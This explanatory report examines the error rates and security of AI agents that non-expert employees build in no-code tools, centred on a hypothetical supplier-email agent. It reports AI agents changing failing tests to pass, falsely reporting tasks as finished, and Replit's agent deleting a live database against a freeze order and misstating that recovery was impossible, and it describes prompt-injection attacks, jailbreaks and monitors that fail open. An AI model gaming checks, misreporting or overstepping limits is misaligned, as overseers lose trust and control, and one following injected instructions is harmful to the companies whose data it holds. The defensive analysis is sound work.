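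The compounding formula also implies that a short trial is weak evidence of reliability. If the agent mishandles 5% of messages, and errors are independent, a trial of two messages has only about a 10% chance of revealing a failure. The clerk would need to test 59 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Once in use, an agent handling 20 messages a day would have a 64% chance of making at least one mistake each day.

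Agent builders are probably overconfident too, though the evidence comes from related activities. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), which analyzes conversations about Python programming, cites laboratory studies in which people accepted generated code without checking it and first-time users relied on it too heavily. Like a spreadsheet builder, the clerk may also be slow to learn of errors. If the agent saves a wrong phone number, nobody will know until someone calls it, and a wrong bank account may go unnoticed until a supplier complains about a missing payment.

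The clerk might ask an AI system to build and test the agent instead. Two recent benchmarks suggest that this could reproduce the same weaknesses. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents from a set of requirements. They tended to fit the examples they could see, delivered software that looked complete but did not work, and reported tasks as finished when their own records showed otherwise. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) found that the builders it audited opened less than 5% of the records containing the evidence they needed, and that the largest losses came from policies they never read. When an agent failed a test, its builder commonly changed the test to match the wrong behavior. The clerk would therefore need to know who wrote the tests and when to judge what a pass means.

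### Where a cell error rate stops making sense

A spreadsheet does exactly what its formulas specify, so counting the wrong formulas gives a definite measure of its errors. The clerk's instructions don't fully determine what the agent does. The model may handle a case the clerk forgot, or mishandle one the clerk described correctly.

Yang and colleagues measured the first possibility. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and left different ones out of the prompts. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7%, and only 22.9% for conditional ones. So a model may well supply the polite greeting that the clerk forgot, but the missing rule about bank details is the kind models were least likely to guess.

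Writing every requirement into the prompt also made models less likely to follow each one. Models followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19 requirements in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o followed each one 85% of the time on average. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones in the study guessed more of the missing requirements, so current models are probably better at both following long lists and filling gaps. The experiment also used constructed prompts and involved no real makers. More useful than the percentages is the finding that a model can compensate for some omissions but not others, so the number of gaps in the instructions cannot predict the number of failures.

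Unlike a spreadsheet, the agent may treat the same input differently each time, so handling an email correctly once is weak evidence that it will do so again. A model update can also change an agent that nobody has edited. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one small update to GPT-4o, the model was on average 14% less likely to mention customer support information when the prompt did not ask for it. If a clerk's agent had always asked for confirmation before changing a bank account without being told to, an update could remove that safeguard. The clerk would therefore do better to write the rule into the agent's instructions, even if the agent already seems to follow it.

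Agents can also fail in ways that spreadsheets cannot, because they take actions. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, a 2026 study of 1,196 failure records from the software site GitHub, found that failures were concentrated in carrying out actions and in the tools, interfaces and infrastructure that agents depend on. For example, the supplier agent could choose the right change and still fail because the database timed out after saving it. If the agent tries again, it may send the supplier two confirmations. GitHub reports come largely from people who work with code, and may overrepresent visible breakdowns relative to quiet mistakes such as updating the wrong supplier.

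Unattended agents also lack a protection that spreadsheets usually have, which is that a person reads the result before acting on it. The Dartmouth researchers suspected that many of the spreadsheet errors they found were harmless because builders watch the important results and correct those. An unattended agent changes the record and writes to the supplier before anyone has looked, so the share of harmless errors in spreadsheets is a poor guide to the share in agents.

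The compounding formula cannot give the probability that the clerk's agent will fail, even if each action counts as a step, because the model determines how many steps to take and receives the result of each one. If a search returns the wrong supplier, the agent may correct the error by searching again, or it may base every later step on the wrong record. The formula is still a good reason to be wary of long chains of actions.

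### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured the error rate of agents that employees built for their own work. Two 2025 papers on non-experts cover related questions, but neither gives a failure rate for agents in daily use at a company. *Botender* presents a system that helps online communities design agents together and generates test cases to expose three common pitfalls in prompts written by people who are not AI experts. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* studied 31 newcomers to agents who used them rather than built them.

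The closest evidence on agents comes from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*. They ran 1,387 test cases through ten workflows from Dify and Coze, two platforms where people build agents by connecting ready-made blocks. The workflows failed in 293 cases, or 21%. Failure rates ranged from 13% for a code generator to 62% for a workflow that repaired faulty programs. Two assistants that answered product questions, a task closer to ordinary office work, failed in 17% and 34% of cases.

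These numbers are not a general error rate for no-code agents, because the researchers chose the workflows, took some of them from the platforms' own templates, and included some deliberately difficult tests. For tasks without a single correct answer, several language models voted on whether the result was acceptable. The study is more informative about causes. The most frequent causes were limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning and poorly designed prompts, while ordinary code caused very few failures. In 32% of failures, the problem became visible in a different block from the one that caused it. A maker who sees a bad reply may therefore rewrite the instruction for replies when the mistake happened during the search.

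Repairs also caused new failures. When Ma and colleagues had AI agents fix the failed workflows without telling them where or why the workflows had failed, the repairs succeeded in 16.3% of cases, and 13.9% of the tests that had previously passed now failed. When the agents were told both where and why, they repaired 66.8%, and new failures fell to 2.8%. A maker who keeps adding sentences to the instructions until one bad example comes out right is working much like the agents that had no diagnosis, and should rerun the old examples after each change.

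A proper study of employee-built agents would need to avoid the problems that the Dartmouth group found in spreadsheet research. It would need to describe how it chose the agents, define errors before looking for them, and separate harmless mistakes from serious ones. It would also need to run each case several times and repeat the tests after model updates. A company could already do much of this for a single agent. The clerk has months of old supplier emails and a record of the changes made by hand in response. The clerk could run those emails through the agent on a copy of the database and compare the results with that record.

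## Access rights and hostile input

Running old supplier emails through the clerk's agent would show how it handles honest mail, but would reveal little about how it handles mail written to deceive it. The harm from hostile mail depends on what the agent's account can do and how easily the text of an email can redirect the agent. People who built systems without writing code were setting access rights incorrectly well before language models arrived. The newer problem is that a stranger can try to take control of a company's software by sending it a few sentences of English.

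### Whose account the agent uses

An agent can access a mailbox or a database through its maker's account, the current user's account, or an account of its own.

When an agent runs under its maker's account, anyone who can use the agent gets the maker's access rights. Suppose a temp in the purchasing department, who may view supplier records but not edit them, asks an agent built by a clerk to correct an address. The agent makes the change under the clerk's sign-in, and the database records it as the clerk's. Microsoft warns administrators that users may get data or carry out actions that only the maker's account permits. Microsoft (2026) also lists this among ten agent misconfigurations seen in real organizations. Makers often choose their own account for convenience during testing and keep it when they publish.

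In Copilot Studio, a new tool uses the end user's account by default, and a maker who switches it to the maker's account gets a warning. That default would not have helped the clerk, whose agent runs unattended. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* states that triggers can use only the maker's credentials, and that an unattended agent needs those credentials for every action that requires a sign-in. Makers see a warning about this before they publish, according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, but they can act on it only by giving up the trigger. Microsoft has since started to change the design. A notice reposted by the company itelio announced that triggers that run on end users' credentials would be in public preview from July 30, 2026. Administrators can also forbid maker credentials, but agents that run in the background without a user's sign-in then fail.

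An agent that runs on the current user's account doesn't borrow the maker's access, so it can do no more than that user can. Microsoft recommends this setup wherever only certain people should see the data, and recommends keeping the maker's account for low-risk uses, such as finding the support phone number for a postal code. But running on the user's account requires someone to be there to sign in. Workspace agents, which are made with OpenAI's own agent-building tool, can also work in the office chat program Slack. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that in Slack they generally rely on a shared connection or one set up by the agent's maker, because Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person.

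Running an agent under the user's account also doesn't protect against hostile text. If a finance director asks an agent to summarize a document that contains instructions aimed at the agent, the agent reads them while it has the finance director's access. The supplier agent has no ordinary user, because it is started by whoever sends the email, and that person usually has no account at the company. Even with the new preview, the agent would be using some employee's access rights at a stranger's request.

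The remaining option is to give the agent its own account. The company can give this account fewer rights than any employee has, see in its logs what the agent did, and switch it off without locking the clerk out of work. However, the agent's rights stay the same whoever is asking, so a temp, a manager and an outsider can all do the same things through it. Setting up the account also takes longer than signing in, because someone must decide what rights it should have.

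In OpenAI's builder, an "agent-owned account" is a single shared connection that the agent uses. Despite the name, it may still run on the maker's access rights. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* advises makers to use a service account for this connection, which belongs to a system rather than a person, and warns against using a personal account without understanding the risks.

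Microsoft's products have a similar gap. Its directory service, Entra, can give an agent its own identity and a human sponsor who is accountable for the agent. The agent can act under that identity alone or on behalf of a signed-in user, in which case the access token names both. Copilot Studio has created these identities automatically for new agents since March 18, 2026. But Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* states that the limits attached to the identity take effect at run time only in Microsoft Teams. Elsewhere, connectors still use the older sign-in method. The clerk's agent could therefore have its own entry in the company directory and still open the supplier database as the clerk.

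### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the access its task requires. In Copilot Studio, for example, a maker who adds a whole connector to an agent gives the agent's identity permission for every operation the connector offers. Adding individual actions instead limits the permission to those actions.

The clerk did the second, which is better but still gives the agent far too much access. "Update a record" lets it change any field for any supplier, including the bank account, although most messages concern a phone number or a new contact. Properly applied, least privilege also limits access to particular fields and rows, but a menu of actions may not offer that option.

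The rule matters more for agents because of an old problem known as the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, in an account of a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

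Like that user, an outsider who writes to the supplier inbox cannot open the supplier database but can reach it through the agent. If a fraudster's email leads the agent to request a change to a bank account, the access checks will work as designed and still allow the change, because the request comes from the clerk's account, which has permission to make it.

Least privilege limits how much a confused deputy can do, but it cannot take away rights that the task needs. An agent whose job includes updating bank accounts needs permission to do so, and no permission setting can distinguish a real supplier from an impostor.

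### No-code leaks before language models

Two cases from before the current builders show how far-reaching ordinary mistakes about access can be. One concerns IFTTT ("If This Then That"), a service for connecting apps and household devices with simple rules called recipes. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, Surbatovich and colleagues (2017) traced how information moved through 19,323 recipes, labeling each trigger and action by who could see its information and who could influence it. A recipe had a secrecy violation if it moved private information somewhere more public, and an integrity violation if a less trusted source could set off a more trusted action. About half of the recipes had one or both.

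That figure counts possible harm. Somebody who sets up a recipe to publish personal photographs may want to do that, and the labels don't record what the person intended. But the supplier agent fits the description of an integrity violation well, since an email from anyone can trigger a change in a company database. An IFTTT recipe always carries out the same action, so an outsider can only choose when it runs and what data goes in, but someone who emails the supplier agent may also influence which action it takes.

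The other case involved real records, exposed through portals built with Power Apps, Microsoft's low-code product for business applications. These portals were websites that could show data from a company's tables. In 2021, the security company UpGuard reported that 47 organizations, including Microsoft, had left a total of 38 million records open to anyone on the internet. The records included COVID-19 contact-tracing data and job applicants' Social Security numbers. A portal could publish a list as a data feed, and anonymous visitors could read the feed unless the maker had also turned on a separate setting for table permissions. Microsoft later turned this setting on by default.

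Forty-seven organizations, including the vendor, made the same mistake with the same setting, so the setting is a large part of the cause, and it would be unfair to blame only careless makers.

### How an email becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits a mixture of commands and data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) traces the problem to how language models receive input. An incoming email, for example, reaches the model in the same text as the maker's instructions, and the model cannot reliably rank the two by where they came from.

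*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker is the person using the agent. In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read later, such as a web page or document, and the user may be innocent.

Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something it should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the company behind the model, while prompt injection harms whoever connected the model to their data. Willison argues that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as somebody else's problem.

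The usual advice to treat outside text as data, never as instructions, is hard to apply to the supplier inbox because the clerk built the agent to act on outside requests, such as an email asking the company to update a phone number. The agent has to follow some of what strangers write and ignore the rest. A fraudster may not need prompt injection. An email in a supplier's name giving a new bank account fits the clerk's instructions, so the agent would make the change.

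### Tenable's travel agent

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a mock travel agent that researchers at Tenable, a security company, built in Copilot Studio to see what a well-meaning maker might expose. Customers could book a trip, receive a summary and change a booking without involving an employee. The researchers stored the bookings, with invented names and card numbers, in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists, and gave the agent restrictive instructions.

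The agent's builders wanted each customer to see only one booking, so they chose the SharePoint action that fetches a single item over the one that fetches several. But when a tester asked for several bookings by number, without any trick, the agent ran the single-item action once for each and returned all the records, including card details. The builders had relied on the action to control which records a customer could see, but it only limited how many came back per call. Nothing checked that the person asking had made the booking. A web page that opened any booking for anyone who typed in its number would leak the same data.

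The price change did involve prompt injection. The agent had permission to update bookings so that customers could edit travel dates and guest numbers. That permission covered every field, including the price, which only the agent's written instructions protected. The testers got the agent to reduce the price from $1,000 to $0 despite those instructions.

A demonstration on one agent cannot show how common such agents are, and Tenable has a commercial interest because it sells a product for securing AI systems. But both mistakes are plausible. An action's name in a menu suggests its purpose, and a maker would need some experience to ask what else it allows. The clerk's "update a supplier's record" action has the same flaw as the travel agent's update action, except that it could change a bank account instead of a price.

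### Zenity's replica of a McKinsey agent

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, built and attacked a slimmed-down copy of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made in Copilot Studio. McKinsey's agent read incoming requests, filled in missing customer details and forwarded each request to the right representative. Microsoft featured it in a video on its YouTube channel.

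The copy, like the original as Zenity describes it, started whenever an email arrived, whoever had sent it. It had a knowledge file listing which employees were responsible for which customers, a connection to customer records in Salesforce, and the ability to send email. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that emails from an outside address led the agent to send back the whole knowledge file and, in a further attack, dozens of full customer records, without any employee clicking on or approving anything.

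Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, issued a fix on April 24, rated the flaw critical and paid an $8,000 reward. The original attacks stopped working after the fix. Zenity's tests suggest that the fix is mainly a filter that recognizes malicious text, and Zenity says that injection remains possible because attackers can phrase the same request in endless ways. The Office 365 IT Pros commentary *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* takes the report seriously because Microsoft did, although its writer is usually suspicious of security vendors' reports. It also treats the fix as a remedy for the specific attack that Zenity described.

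A replica can show that a configuration is dangerous, but not that McKinsey lost any data or that an attack on the original would have worked. Zenity connected Salesforce where the original used several databases, and McKinsey may have had protections that a video does not show. The replica's knowledge file had about ten rows. Zenity writes of extracting the entire customer database, but its evidence is dozens of records, as many as would fit in one email. An attacker could presumably have sent more emails, though an unusual run of outgoing messages might have attracted attention.

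The test is still the closest published match to the supplier agent, which also starts when any email arrives, looks up records and replies. It also suggests that experienced makers choose this design too, since a large consulting firm built the original agent and Microsoft showed it to customers as an example of what the product could do.

### What the custom GPT study measured

A much larger study measured a different risk. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and files and can publish in OpenAI's store. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) automatically sent a fixed set of prompts to a sample of 14,904 custom GPTs and concluded that over 95% lacked adequate protection.

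The study had seven tests, most of them jailbreaks. In one, 96.51% of the GPTs gave dangerous instructions when the request was framed as role-play. In another, 91.22% wrote a phishing email. About 92% disclosed their own hidden instructions, which is the most relevant result for a company because makers sometimes paste passwords or access keys into an agent's instructions. None of the tests tried to make a GPT misuse a connected database or send out private records, so the results do not show that a purchasing agent, for example, would hand over its supplier list.

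The sample is also smaller than it looks. The results by category cover about 4,650 GPTs, apparently because the researchers tested only 200 from each of two catch-all categories. The 95% figure also depends on what counts as adequate. In the seven named categories, 0.47% of the GPTs resisted every test, 2.47% failed every test, and the other 97% or so resisted some and failed others.

Makers account for only part of this. Ogundoyin and colleagues gave the same prompts to eight uncustomized OpenAI models, and every model failed at least one test. GPT-4 failed three. The custom GPTs did worse overall, which suggests that customization can weaken a model's defenses. But the comparison is loose because several of the uncustomized models were newer than the custom GPTs, which were built between November 2023 and January 2024.

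The study also argues that some GPTs resisted attacks because of their makers' precautions, since the most and least resistant ones reported the same underlying models. The evidence for this is weak, because 11 of the 21 GPTs that resisted every attack refused to name their model, and a chatbot's answer about which model it runs on is unreliable.

### The three-part test and the supplier agent

Makers can apply a test from Willison's article without any security training. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, is exposed to text that an attacker could control, and can send information out. An attacker can get such an agent to fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid combining all three.

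The supplier agent has all three. Its private data are the supplier database and the spreadsheet of names and account numbers that the clerk uploaded as a knowledge file. Anyone who knows its address can send it text. It replies to every sender, so its confirmation message can also carry data out. A hostile email could make it reply with other suppliers' account numbers, much as Zenity's copy returned its knowledge file.

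Removing any one of the three would break that route, and the clerk has several ways to do it:

- **Private data:** The clerk could delete the spreadsheet, which the agent hardly needs because it can look suppliers up, and restrict each look-up to the supplier in question.
- **Untrusted text:** The trigger could accept mail only from addresses already on file. Zenity recommends this, but it would shut out a supplier's new sales contact, and an attacker may have broken into a supplier's real mailbox.
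- **A way out:** The agent could save its replies as drafts for the clerk to send, or send a fixed confirmation that contains nothing from the database.

The last of these looks easiest if email is the agent's only way to send information out, but there may be others. Willison points out that an agent can also leak data by loading an image from an outside address or by offering a link for somebody to click, so a maker has to consider every tool, not only the one labeled "send".

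The test does not cover theft that requires no outgoing message. An agent that reads untrusted text and has permission to change a supplier's bank account could redirect the company's payments to a fraudster, even if it never replied to anyone. Tenable's free trip was a failure of this kind, since no data left the system. A maker should therefore ask, as a fourth question, what a stranger could get the agent to change.

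### What the maker caused and what any agent suffers

The incidents involve both preventable setup errors and a weakness that every current agent shares. The table sorts them by which problems would have remained after sensible changes to the setup.

| Failure | A setup that would have prevented it | What an attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agent shows other customers' card details | Customers can open only their own bookings, and card details are stored elsewhere | Very little, because the check does not depend on how anyone words a request |
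| Travel agent cuts a price to $0 | The agent cannot write to the price field | Unwanted changes to dates or guest numbers |
| McKinsey replica sends out its knowledge file | Only listed senders can start the agent, and it replies only to them | A hostile message from a listed sender's mailbox |
| McKinsey replica sends out customer records | The look-up returns only the sender's own record | Misuse of that one record |
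| Supplier agent changes a bank account | The clerk phones the supplier before approving the change | A fraud good enough to fool the clerk too |

Most of the damage comes from how an agent is set up. A model that could always recognize hostile text would still have shown the other customers' bookings, because nothing in that request looked hostile. Microsoft's list of ten misconfigurations includes the same sort of error. Its example is a help-desk agent that a support team member connects to an internal database and publishes without requiring a login, assuming only colleagues will use it. According to Microsoft, even this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems, and security teams seldom get any signal when someone creates one. The post gives no figures on how common such agents are.

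But the maker is not always responsible for "the setup". A clerk who built the supplier agent in Copilot Studio before the summer of 2026 had to use personal credentials, because triggers accepted nothing else. The open feeds in Power Apps resulted from a default setting. It is fair to blame makers for uploading a spreadsheet of account numbers that the agent did not need, but less fair to blame them when the agent would work only with a risky setup.

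The remaining problem is that the model cannot separate instructions from data, which also affects products built by experienced engineers. Willison lists more than a dozen such products in which researchers demonstrated data theft by injection between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack, GitHub's coding assistant and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The companies behind them could usually fix the flaw within days or weeks by closing the route the data escaped by. Nobody does that for the clerk's agent, whose combination of mailbox, database and reply exists at only one company.

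### Whether newer models solve the problem

The best-known success rates for injection were measured on older models and don't describe the strongest models of late 2026. Chhabra and colleagues' survey cites two of these rates. In one study, 94.4% of the agents tested were vulnerable, and in another, attackers who adapted their methods got past eight different defenses about half the time.

An agent may not run on one of those models, however. When the security company Pluto Security examined Copilot Studio, agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 by default to choose their actions, while a tool for single steps defaulted to GPT-4.1 mini, an older and much smaller model. One message could pass through models chosen in three different settings, each of which the maker can change. A good result for a company's newest model is therefore weak evidence about an agent that a maker set up months ago and has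 not changed since.

In their 2026 advice, vendors still treat injection as an open problem. In February, Microsoft warned that an injected instruction could lead an agent to email internal data to outsiders, and recommended human approval for high-risk actions. According to OpenAI's help page for workspace agents, current in late 2026, an agent asks before it writes to an app unless the maker changes the setting. OpenAI tells makers to keep that protection for risky workflows. Willison, who has followed the subject through 2026, still calls the three-part combination "a nasty security hole". The vendors have the most to gain from declaring the problem solved, but they have not done so. Their warnings are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed, since a vendor has reason to warn customers even about rare events.

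A low success rate would also protect the supplier inbox less than it seems to, because an attacker can send as many emails as they like. Willison says vendors advertise filters that stop a share of attacks such as 95%. By the formula used for spreadsheet errors, a filter with that rate gives an attacker a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 emails. If only 1% of attacks succeed, the chance reaches 63% after 100 emails. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. Sending the same text again may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from the agent's replies may do better than the formula predicts. The company needs to know how well the agent resists a persistent attacker, which a test with one attempt per attack cannot measure.

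Meanwhile, agents are gaining more ways to act. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, as estimated from downloads. Software development accounts for 90% of those downloads, so office agents may have changed less. But the study's reasoning about risk applies to them too: an agent can carry out a malicious instruction only if it has a tool for it.

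Better models will therefore reduce the number of successful attacks on the clerk's agent without making its access rights safe. The agent can overwrite any supplier's bank account under the clerk's sign-in, and one successful attack could send a large payment to the wrong place. Removing the agent's permission to edit the bank account field would stop that attack whichever model the agent runs on, though the clerk would have to spend a few minutes making each requested change by hand.

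## Guardrails: what a platform can enforce

Vendors use the word "guardrail" both for removing the supplier agent's permission to edit bank accounts and for adding a sentence to its instructions telling it to be careful with bank details. Removing the permission works whatever the model outputs, while the instruction works only if the model follows it. To judge a guardrail, a company needs to know how it works and who can turn it off.

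### Instructions, filters and enforced restrictions

An instruction is text that the model reads along with everything else. The clerk could write "never change a bank account unless the request comes from an address on file", and the agent would probably comply most of the time. But a hostile email may override the rule, as Tenable's testers did with the price rule in their travel agent. Anyone who can edit the agent can also delete the rule.

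Microsoft (2026) describes a finance agent much like the clerk's. It starts when mail arrives at an invoice address, creates or updates a payment record and replies to the sender. Its instructions limit it to invoices and basic finance questions, but an outsider could still send an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to search its knowledge files for sensitive information and email back the results. Microsoft wrote this scenario to explain a security product, but Zenity's replica of the McKinsey agent failed in much the same way.

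A filter estimates whether a message or planned action is harmful, so it will miss some attacks and block some harmless messages. Copilot Studio's built-in filters for prompt injection are on by default, but detecting an attack doesn't always stop it. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a rating of the product by the security firm Adversa AI, cites a 2026 vulnerability in which a filter flagged hidden instructions in a SharePoint form, but the agent still emailed the data out.

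An enforced restriction operates outside the model, in the software that carries out the model's requests. If an administrator blocks a connector, the agent cannot use it, even if text in an email leads the model to request it. Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities* contrasts this with human review, because reviewers don't need to catch misuse of a connector that is already blocked.

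Administrators control some restrictions, and makers control others. A restriction that the maker can turn off still protects against a hostile email, but not against a maker who turns it off in a hurry.

### Data policies and their gaps

Copilot Studio runs on Power Platform, Microsoft's family of low-code products, and administrators manage both from the same admin center. Their main tool there is the data policy, which sorts connectors into Business, Non-Business and Blocked groups. Makers cannot use blocked connectors or combine connectors from different groups.

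Microsoft has enforced data policies for all customers since early 2025 and no longer exempts individual agents. But until a customer writes a policy, every maker can use every connector. Even a new policy changes little, according to Microsoft's *Connector classification*, because it puts all connectors in the Non-Business group, where they can exchange data freely until an administrator moves some of them.

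A policy can also block certain features, such as agents that work without a sign-in, web requests to outside addresses, and uploaded documents. If an agent breaks the policy, the platform disables the publish button and lets the maker download a list of the violations. Blocking uploaded documents would have kept the clerk's spreadsheet of account numbers out of the agent, but it would also have kept out the purchasing handbook.

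The supplier agent depends on Outlook, Microsoft's mail service. Ordinary data policies cannot block Outlook, SharePoint, Excel or Dataverse, Microsoft's database for business applications, because Microsoft considers these connectors essential. Administrators can only put them in different groups, which prevents an agent from combining them. ASD's *Connectors and Data Loss Prevention policies*, a template from Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, puts Outlook in the Business group and Dataverse in Non-Business. If the clerk's company applied that grouping to agents and kept its supplier records in Dataverse, the clerk couldn't build the supplier agent. Nobody else could combine company mail with Dataverse in an agent either, even for a harmless purpose. The looser *DLP Policy*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), puts Outlook in the same group as SQL Server,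 another common database, so a maker could connect the two.

Administrators may also want to stop agents from starting automatically. According to Microsoft's guide to data policies, they can do this by blocking the Microsoft Copilot Studio connector, but *Connector classification* lists that connector as one that cannot be blocked. Administrators should test this control before relying on it.

Newer controls are more precise. In June 2026, Microsoft announced the general release of advanced connector policies, which block every certified connector and action that an administrator has not approved. They can also restrict Outlook and the other connectors that ordinary policies cannot block. According to a later notice reposted by itelio, Microsoft has disabled the feature and will announce a new release date.

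Even a policy for individual actions would not solve the clerk's problem, because the agent's one update action covers every field. The company would have to limit the agent's rights in the supplier database itself or build a narrower action that can change only contact details.

### Separate environments

In Power Platform, an environment is a container that holds agents and apps and has its own policies. All employees have access to the default environment, so Microsoft says a data policy is especially critical there.

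Microsoft's *Personal Developer Environments* describes the trouble its own IT department had with a default environment that held tens of thousands of apps and workflows. Any common setting was too loose for some work and too strict for the rest. By April 2025 the company was sending each maker's new work to a personal environment instead. It now has more than 100,000 of these and applies policies to them as a group. The number of new workflows grew 32% month over month after the change, which suggests that it did not discourage makers. Microsoft gives no figures on leaks or errors before and after, and the article promotes a feature the company sells.

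Other companies have to turn this feature on. Microsoft requires premium licenses for people who run what they build in these environments. Makers become administrators of their own environments, although central policies still apply. *Microsoft Power Platform*, a security baseline from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lets only named administrators create the main types of environment.

A personal environment separates the clerk's agent from other people's agents but not from the supplier database. If the clerk connects a half-finished agent to the live database, a mistake during testing can change real suppliers' records. Safe testing also requires a copy of the database and a test inbox.

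### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin was able to recover it.

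The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the database if it didn't comply. Programmers have long kept test and live systems apart because people make this kind of mistake too, for example by running a command meant for test data on real customers' records. If the two systems have separate databases and credentials, a mistake in testing can destroy only test data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, easier restoration from backups, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change code. Separating the databases is an enforced restriction if the agent has no credentials for the live one. The planning mode also protects the data, but only while someone has it switched on.

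The supplier agent must eventually work on the live database, so separation protects the company only until the clerk publishes the agent. After that, the agent's access rights matter more. Backups also help less with payment fraud than with a deleted table. The company can restore the supplier's old bank account number in seconds, but it may not recover a payment already sent to the fraudster.

### Sign-in and sharing limits

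New agents in Copilot Studio require users to sign in with a Microsoft account. A maker can choose "No authentication" instead, which lets anyone with the link chat with the agent. Administrators can remove that option with a data policy or a separate setting for the whole environment. If the two conflict, the stricter one applies, according to a notice reposted by itelio.

By default, makers can share a Copilot Studio agent with any number of people. Microsoft lets administrators set a maximum or forbid sharing with whole groups, but only in its Managed Environments and only for agents that require a sign-in. A new limit doesn't remove anyone who already has access. In Copilot Studio lite, a simpler version of the builder, every user can share an agent with the entire organization by default, according to itelio's *Org-Wide Sharing Control for Agents Built in Copilot Studio lite*.

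These controls protect the chat window. They would have helped with the unauthenticated help-desk agent in Microsoft's list of misconfigurations, but they don't stop a fraudster who writes to the supplier inbox, which he can do without opening the chat window or being on the list of users.

### Checking each action before it runs

Administrators can connect Copilot Studio to an outside monitoring service, such as Microsoft Defender. Before an agent uses a tool, the platform sends the service the recent conversation, the tool's name and the values the agent would enter. The service then allows or blocks the action. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, Defender blocks the search of the knowledge files and alerts the security team.

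This monitoring is off until an administrator sets it up, and the service has only one second to answer. If no answer arrives in time, Microsoft lets the action go ahead by default, which engineers call failing open. Microsoft also offers a setting that blocks the action instead. Blocking is the better choice for bank details, because a supplier can usually wait a day for a correction. But the setting covers all agent actions in that environment, so a slow monitoring service would block harmless actions too.

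Defender would probably be better at catching a hidden instruction than a simple lie about a new bank account. It could block the change if something else looked suspicious, but it cannot check whether the supplier has changed banks.

A company can also write its own monitoring service. The platform sends the service the proposed values, so the service could apply a fixed rule, such as blocking every update that includes a new bank account number. Combined with the setting that blocks unanswered requests, this rule would be an enforced restriction that the clerk could not remove. However, a programmer would have to build the service and someone would have to keep it running, so changing the database permission is simpler if the database allows it.

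### Approval steps

An approval step is reliable only if the agent cannot bypass it. Copilot Studio's computer-use tool lets an agent operate a screen much as a person would, and the agent can ask for human review as it works. Microsoft tells makers not to treat these requests as a fail-safe, because the system may proceed without asking.

The clerk could instead put the approval into a fixed workflow. Microsoft (2025) describes a step that sends a person a form, for example to confirm a procurement order. If the workflow changes the supplier's record only after someone approves, the model cannot skip the approval. The clerk would also have to remove the agent's original action for updating records, because otherwise the model could use it to bypass the workflow.

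This takes considerably more work than writing a sentence in the instructions. Microsoft's training exercise *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)* runs to 28 pages. It covers a whole agent with several stages of approval, so the clerk's single step should be easier, but many makers would still need help.

Microsoft (2026) has also announced a simpler control, which its product roadmap still listed as in development in September. The maker turns on approval for a particular tool, and the platform pauses whenever the agent tries to use it. A person can approve the action, approve the tool for the rest of the session, or deny it. This check works regardless of the agent's instructions, but only if the maker has turned it on. Approval requests appear in the chat program where people use the agent, so an agent that starts by itself at night needs someone to receive them.

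### What would stop a false change of bank details

The table applies these controls to an email from a fraudster who wants the agent to replace a supplier's bank account number.

| Control | Default | Effect on the false change | Cost to the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify the sender | None until the clerk writes one | Less likely | A minute of typing |
| Built-in injection filter | On | Less likely if the email contains hidden instructions, little effect on a plain lie | An honest email occasionally fails |
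| Mail and supplier database in separate data groups | Not separated | Stops it | The clerk cannot build the agent |
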